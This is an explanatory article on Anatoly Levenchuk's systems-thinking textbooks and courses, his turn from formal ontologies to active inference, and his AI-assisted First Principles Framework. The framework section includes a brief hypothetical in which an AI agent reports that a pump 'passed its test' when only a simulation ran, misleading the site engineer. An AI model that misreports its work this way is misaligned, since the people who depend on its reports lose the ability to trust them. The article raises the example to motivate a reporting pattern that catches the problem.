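Levenchuk revises his textbooks often and tends to put the year in the title. The books and the courses largely share their text. These are the editions with clear dates:

| Work | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| *Systems Thinking 2019* | 2019 | A textbook in the form of an online course, with tests and a certificate for those who answer every question |
| *Education for the Educated 2020* | Summer 2020 | The general disciplines that make people quicker to grasp a new field |
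| *Systems Thinking 2020* | 2020; English text December 2021 | How to manage attention in complex group projects |
| *Systems Thinking*, online course text | 2024 | An update that ends with the three generations |

*Education for the Educated* set out an early version of the intelligence stack. Its reviewer in *Education for educated 2020*, a longtime reader of Levenchuk's blog, had taken the course of the same name that May. In the reviewer's summary, there are thousands of applied disciplines, such as particular sales techniques, but far fewer transdisciplines, so it makes sense to study the transdisciplines first. The reviewer also took from the book that existing works on psychology, philosophy, fitness, management and engineering were all out of date by 2020.

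Ontolog Forum also credits Levenchuk with textbooks on methodology, systems engineering, systems management, natural and artificial intelligence, and education as "person engineering". The courses are the best guide to what most of these books cover. Methodology treats the life cycle as a set of practices rather than a sequence of jobs. Each practice consists of a discipline and the tools that support it, and coffee-making is used as an example. Teams also learn to track "alphas", the few things whose state matters throughout a project, such as the commercial opportunity and the system itself. Systems engineering applies this approach to building physical systems, and systems management applies it to companies. "Person engineering" applies it to education, where the system being built is a person's skills. The systems thinking course already has a section called "Mastery as a System".

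The English versions vary in quality. Ivan Metelkin translated *Systems Thinking 2020* by hand. The later course site looks like unchecked machine translation. Several sections are titled "Error", and one page ends with a request to provide the Russian text for translation.

Ian Glendinning, the engineer who writes Psybertron, reviewed the English text of *Systems Thinking 2020* in April 2022. He recommended it and found the translation "entirely intelligible", though he thought it needed editing by a native speaker. Its 358 pages included no index or bibliography, and the references were links in the text. He liked the combination of practical "cheat sheets" with explanations of where the methods came from, and he approved of the treatment of definitions. Levenchuk advises readers to put off naming a thing as long as possible and to talk about its properties and what it does, because a definition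 tends to end thinking too early.

Glendinning's review was friendly and early. He already knew Levenchuk and Agroskin and called them "still the smartest people I ever met anywhere in any context". By his own account, he had read less than a tenth of the book, so his opinion of the translation and layout is more reliable than his opinion of the method.

### Students and results

The school is small. In the 2023 paper, Levenchuk wrote that "several hundred people a week" were learning from its curriculum. His later Ontolog Forum biography gives about 120 students a day on its courses. Both figures could describe the same enrolment if most students study only some days a week, but the school advises them to read every day. If they follow that advice, enrolment has fallen. Both figures come from Levenchuk or the school.

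There appear to be no independent studies of what students gain and no detailed published criticism of the teaching, though there are a few testimonials. In June 2020, at a conference session that followed up on a talk by Levenchuk, Sergei Pchelyakov presented a project that was 20 percent behind schedule at its midpoint. He said these methods helped it finish almost 20 percent early. This is only one project, and there is no way to know how it would have gone without them.

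Maxim Tsepkov, chief solutions architect at the software company CUSTIS, told an analysts' conference in May 2024 that the school's teaching of rational and systems thinking was the best, in his opinion, adding "not an advertisement". His talk included a good example of a mistake that systems thinking can prevent, though it did not evaluate the school. A company's software automatically assigned each incoming payment to the customer's oldest open contract. The company wanted to choose the contract itself, and the obvious solution was to add a field to the payment form. But only the sales manager knew which contract the customer was paying for, and the accountants, who filled in the form in a hurry, would have picked the first one on the list. Asking who would use the new field and what they knew exposed the problem before anyone wrote the code. An experienced analyst might ask this without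 taking a course, but the school's tables of roles and systems make it harder to forget.

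## How did artificial intelligence become a standing theme?

Levenchuk came to artificial intelligence through ontology. For decades, many researchers expected to build AI by writing down knowledge in logical form and having a program draw conclusions from it. TechInvestLab's editing software followed this approach, although it could not draw the conclusions. The 2012 project with ABBYY was an attempt to have software read technical prose. It is unclear when Levenchuk first wrote or spoke about neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and now dominate AI. Any early mentions are most likely on his Russian blog. Dated texts make the change easier to follow from 2020 onwards.

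### The verdict on formal ontologies

In October 2023 Levenchuk wrote that after the peak of 2008–2013, people stopped seeing formal ontologies, his old field, as an advance in creating AI. Supporters renamed them "knowledge graphs", meaning networks of linked facts, but even that did not help. The semantic web, a plan to publish such facts across the internet so that programs could reason with them, never became the mainstream "Web 3.0" its supporters expected.

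Levenchuk's verdict is about reputation. He does not say that ISO 15926 was a mistake or that neural networks caused the decline. But his judgement has held up. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and other data, and their developers did not build them by extending an ontology like the one in ISO 15926.

He kept the word "ontology" for what the school teaches, which is a guide to people's attention. In the blog version of the paper, ailev interprets even the usual definition, a "formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization", as describing such a guide.

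### Meaning by statistics

*Systems Thinking 2020* had already argued against relying on fixed definitions. In a passage that Psybertron quotes from the English text of December 2021, Levenchuk writes that use in different contexts determines the meanings of words "statistically, not precisely". He says that instead of reading definitions, readers guess what a term means from long texts about different situations and from the other terms that appear beside it. One section title adapts the Russian philosopher Shchedrovitsky's remark that a definition is a coffin for a dead thought.

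A language model learns words in a similar way. During training, it receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. If the text is "the pump stopped leaking after the technician replaced the", then "seal" and "gasket" are both much more likely to come next than "invoice". After many such sentences, the model represents "seal" and "gasket" by similar lists of numbers, but represents "seal" differently in a sentence about fish and ice. It learns this without being given a definition of either word. Under ISO 15926, by contrast, two firms give a seal the same meaning in their programs by pointing both programs to the same entry in a library.

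On Levenchuk's theory of meaning, a program that learned from usage had a good chance of working, while one that depended on exact definitions did not. Calling the passage a prediction of ChatGPT, which came out about a year after the English text, would still be too generous. Linguists had proposed since the 1950s that a word's neighbours reveal its meaning, and Levenchuk was also writing about human readers, who have diagrams and can often go and look at the pump.

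Ian Glendinning, Psybertron's author, had spent years modelling dictionaries of engineering terms. He drew the milder conclusion that library definitions, which tend to have the form "a B is an A where X applies", are never as precise as they look but are still worth writing down. He compared them to a fence between neighbours, which makes a boundary dispute easier to settle because both sides know where the boundary was supposed to be.

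### Active inference

In April 2022 Glendinning reported that Levenchuk's next book would take a more biological and evolutionary approach. The 2023 paper and the 2024 course text did take that approach, drawing mainly on active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. By then Levenchuk and Friston were both on the advisory board of the Active Inference Lab.

In this theory, an agent constantly predicts what it is about to sense. Its surprise at an observation *o* is $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to that observation. If the probability was 0.9, the surprise is about 0.1; if it was 0.01, the surprise is about 4.6. An agent can rarely calculate this directly, because it would have to consider every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. It can work with an upper limit instead, called free energy:

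$F = -\ln p(o) + D$

Here *D*, which is never negative, measures how far the agent's beliefs about the hidden causes are from the best beliefs it could hold given the observation. The agent can reduce *F* by revising its beliefs, which lowers *D*, or by acting so that it senses something it expected, which lowers the first term. For example, someone who expects to be warm and feels a draught can work out that a window is open and then shut it. Free energy here is a measure of information. Levenchuk notes that the name comes from thermodynamics, where free energy occupies the same place in the formulas.

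The 2023 paper applies this to everything that keeps its shape over time, from elementary particles to societies. It draws on work by Chris Fields, James Glazebrook, Michael Levin and Friston. On this view, a molecule is a "proto-agent" that measures its surroundings whenever it interacts with them. The paper also treats construction as the inverse of measurement, with both being interactions between systems.

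In 2022 Levenchuk sent Glendinning a serious objection, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues. In a statistical model, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once the values in the blanket are known, the outside adds no information about the inside. Friston and others treat real boundaries, such as the membrane of a cell, as Markov blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues replied that this confuses a model with the thing it represents, since "a model of the sun is not itself hot".

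Glendinning published Levenchuk's comments on his blog, Psybertron, on a page titled *Camille Paglia* after an unrelated post. Levenchuk answered that there are more relations to consider than the one between map and territory. A functional object also differs from the physical object that implements it, as position P-101 differs from the pump installed there. When a biologist writes that a membrane "implements" a Markov blanket, Levenchuk reads the sentence as a classification. The membrane belongs to a type of object in physics, and a mathematical object represents that type. On this reading, mathematics is the most general ontology, physics the middle one, and cells or pumps the working one.

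This is a good account of what a careful biologist could mean, but only measurement can show whether a particular membrane fits the mathematics. The 2023 paper doesn't return to the objection. There is also a problem for Levenchuk's own method, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper, of making guesses and keeping those that survive criticism. If everything that lasts counts as minimising free energy, even a stone confirms the theory, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute it.

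### Machines, people and firms as constructors

The paper discusses machines mainly through Deutsch's idea of a constructor, which can change its surroundings repeatedly while staying intact. A welding robot is a constructor because it can weld one car body after another, but a match is not, because it can light only one fire.

A computer is also a constructor, since it turns inputs into outputs and is then ready for new ones. Following Deutsch, Levenchuk counts the human brain as a universal computer, meaning a physical device that can carry out any computation. He also counts a group of people together with their computers as one. A design office in which engineers work with an AI model is therefore a single constructor that turns requirements into designs. The office contains smaller constructors, and the factory that builds from its designs is another constructor. The paper has no special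 category for AI and classifies systems only by their degree of agency, from inert matter to robots, intelligent agents and hybrids of them. It concludes with a call for an ontology that covers systems "regardless of their level of 'intelligence'".

This shared description is practical for project planning because a manager can ask of an employee, a supplier or a program what it changes, what design it works from, and whether it can repeat the change. The description leaves out equally important differences, such as who is liable when the design fails.

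Levenchuk claims that engineers can improve on evolution by replacing random mutations with "smart" ones, and he cites *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), by Joel Lehman and colleagues. Earlier evolutionary programs changed computer code more or less at random, and most of the changes broke it. Lehman and colleagues had a language model propose the changes instead. The model had learned from code that people wrote, so its changes were more likely to leave a working program. This part of the paper has held up, since language models now routinely write and revise software.

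Levenchuk also extends the term "system", less convincingly, to abstract objects and communities whose members never meet, although a system normally consists of interacting parts. He draws on the philosopher Kit Fine, who describes wholes through the operations that build them from parts, and adds that some physical device must carry out those operations. In his account, the members of a scattered community therefore interact in the computer or brain of whoever reasons about them. For example, if an engineer is planning a recall of a faulty pump, the pump's owners in different countries form a system because the engineer is thinking about them together, even though they have no contact with each other. By that standard, almost any mailing list that someone reads is a system, which makes the term much less useful.

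### How much do the physics and biology support?

Much of the unification depends on similar formulas. Levenchuk argues that when the same mathematics describes different things, it is worth asking whether they share a general nature, and that researchers can merge ontologies by following such analogies. Physicists reason like this, often successfully. A weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit obey the same equation, so an engineer can study one by building the other. Some predictions carry over, but the circuit has no weight or spring, so researchers have to check separately whether anything else does.

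The paper's main experimental evidence comes from Brett Kagan and colleagues (2022), who connected living neurons in a dish to the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received predictable stimulation when they hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when they missed. The theory implies that they should learn to avoid the unpredictable kind, and their play did improve. Levenchuk calls this one of the strongest confirmations of the theory. It is striking evidence about neurons, although their play might instead have improved simply because the random stimulation broke up whatever pattern of activity came before a miss. The experiment did not test whether molecules or companies behave in the same way.

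The other large claim comes from biology, in Vanchurin and colleagues' theory of evolution as learning. They started by observing that similar quantities appear in thermodynamics, machine learning and evolutionary biology. Their term "frustration" comes from the physics of magnets. If three magnets sit in a triangle and each pair has lower energy when its magnets point in opposite directions, at least one pair must still point the same way. In evolution, the conflict may be between a cell and the body it belongs to, and the result is a good arrangement but not the best possible one. When a new level of organization appears, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular bodies, free energy drops sharply, but the new arrangement is also imperfect.

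From this Levenchuk derives a law that the number of levels in evolving systems inevitably grows. The work he cites for growing complexity used biological examples, and he extends it to machines and even inert matter. "Inevitably" is too strong even for biology. Tapeworms have lost the gut their ancestors had, and many other parasites have become simpler in similar ways. The cited theory may well explain how new levels can arise, but that is a weaker result than a law under which data centres must eventually combine into something larger.

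### Working with language models

By 2025 Levenchuk was using AI models as well as writing about them. His light-hearted blog post *Новая Gemini 2.5 pro обо мне, любимом* ("The new Gemini 2.5 Pro on my beloved self"), which includes a photo stamped 2 May 2025, describes asking Google's model "Who is Anatoly Levenchuk?" He was pleased that a large model finally had some information about him, instead of describing him as a famous footballer. He was most amused by the visible reasoning, which included "He's just a Russian systems guy", followed by a note that this was too dismissive and that the answer should stress why he was notable.

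Such a biography proves little. The answer included no source for its description of Levenchuk as founder of the School of Systems Management, and he wondered where the model had got its information. It also listed "the importance of clear definitions" among his themes, although he compares definitions to coffins. Levenchuk would not write that the model "says" things about him and suggested "computes" instead. He expected that after "all these repositionings and rebrandings" the description of him as an educator would soon disappear. That had not happened by July 2026, when the school still offered courses.

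How he uses AI in teaching is less clear. The school has its AI bot, but there seems to be no public account of what it does for students or whether they learn more with it.

### The First Principles Framework

Levenchuk's largest known project with AI models is the First Principles Framework (FPF), a long specification of how to reason about complicated work. The September 2025 edition (Levenchuk, 2025), subtitled "An Operating System for Thought", lists him as primary author "with LLM assistance" (LLM stands for large language model). In the July 2026 edition, the credit became "with AI-agent assistance". Neither phrase indicates how much of the text the models wrote. Levenchuk publishes the framework on his own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and others have copied it from there.

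According to the *Preface (non-normative)* of the First Principles Framework (FPF), the framework consists of a small core that applies to any subject, plus patterns that extend it. Its subjects are systems, "epistemes" (claims to knowledge), and the organisations and communities that build them. FPF calls all of these holons, things that can be treated both as wholes and as parts. Each pattern follows a fixed form that describes the setting, the problem, the "forces" that pull a solution in different directions, and the solution. It ends with a checklist that lets a reviewer decide whether a piece of work complies.

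In a hypothetical case, an AI agent working on a pumping station reports that a pump "passed its test", meaning that a simulation went well. The site engineer thinks someone ran the actual machine. Two forces conflict here, because busy people want short reports but a reviewer needs to know what the test involved. A suitable pattern would require the report to name the object tested and the evidence, and would include a checklist for spotting missing information.

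*Start Here*, part of FPF Reference, an outside guide to the framework, uses the start of a project as its example. It covers responsibilities, working method, plans and what actually happened, which are easy to confuse because "Anna tests the pump" can mean that testing is Anna's job, that she is due to do it on Tuesday, or that she has done it. Readers can look up patterns by number in FPF Reference, and programs, including AI agents, can consult the text through its server.

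The stated purpose shifted within a year. The 2025 edition promised a "transdisciplinary" architecture for thinking, in line with the intelligence stack. By July 2026 Levenchuk was offering help with "mixed human and AI work" for projects that had "outgrown one clever conversation". In such projects, meanings, evidence and decisions must stay consistent across people, tools and AI agents. ISO 15926 addressed much of the same problem for older software, which could not guess what a supplier meant by "pressure". A language model will always produce a guess, which may differ in the next conversation. Written definitions are useful again as a check on that guess, much as Glendinning's fences are.

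Levenchuk's January 2026 edition of *First Principles Framework (FPF)* describes the framework as already in use in working projects, but calls it an "eternal alpha", alpha meaning software too early in development to count as finished. The outside copies and the guide show that some people found FPF worth their time, but not that teams using it make fewer mistakes than teams with a good project manager and an ordinary glossary. FPF is still a framework under one person's name and has not yet become the shared ontology that Levenchuk hoped for in 2023.

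### General AI, risk and regulation

The 2023 paper contains one claim relevant to general AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Levenchuk writes that universal computers and living mathematicians are "computationally equivalent", which means that either could carry out any computation the other can, given enough time and memory. If that is right, computers could in principle do any mathematics that people can. The claim gives no date for general AI and does not imply that building it would be wise.

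Levenchuk does not appear to have stated a position in English on the dangers of AI, on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) or on regulation. He may have done so in Russian, and his libertarian politics are not enough to establish his position. The 2023 paper says that the ideal goal of systems thinking is to change the world "for the better", and that current literature can supply judgements about which ideas help. It does not discuss who decides what counts as better. This omission matters more when some of the agents are machines, because an agent built on active inference acts to make its expectations come true, and somebody has to choose those expectations.
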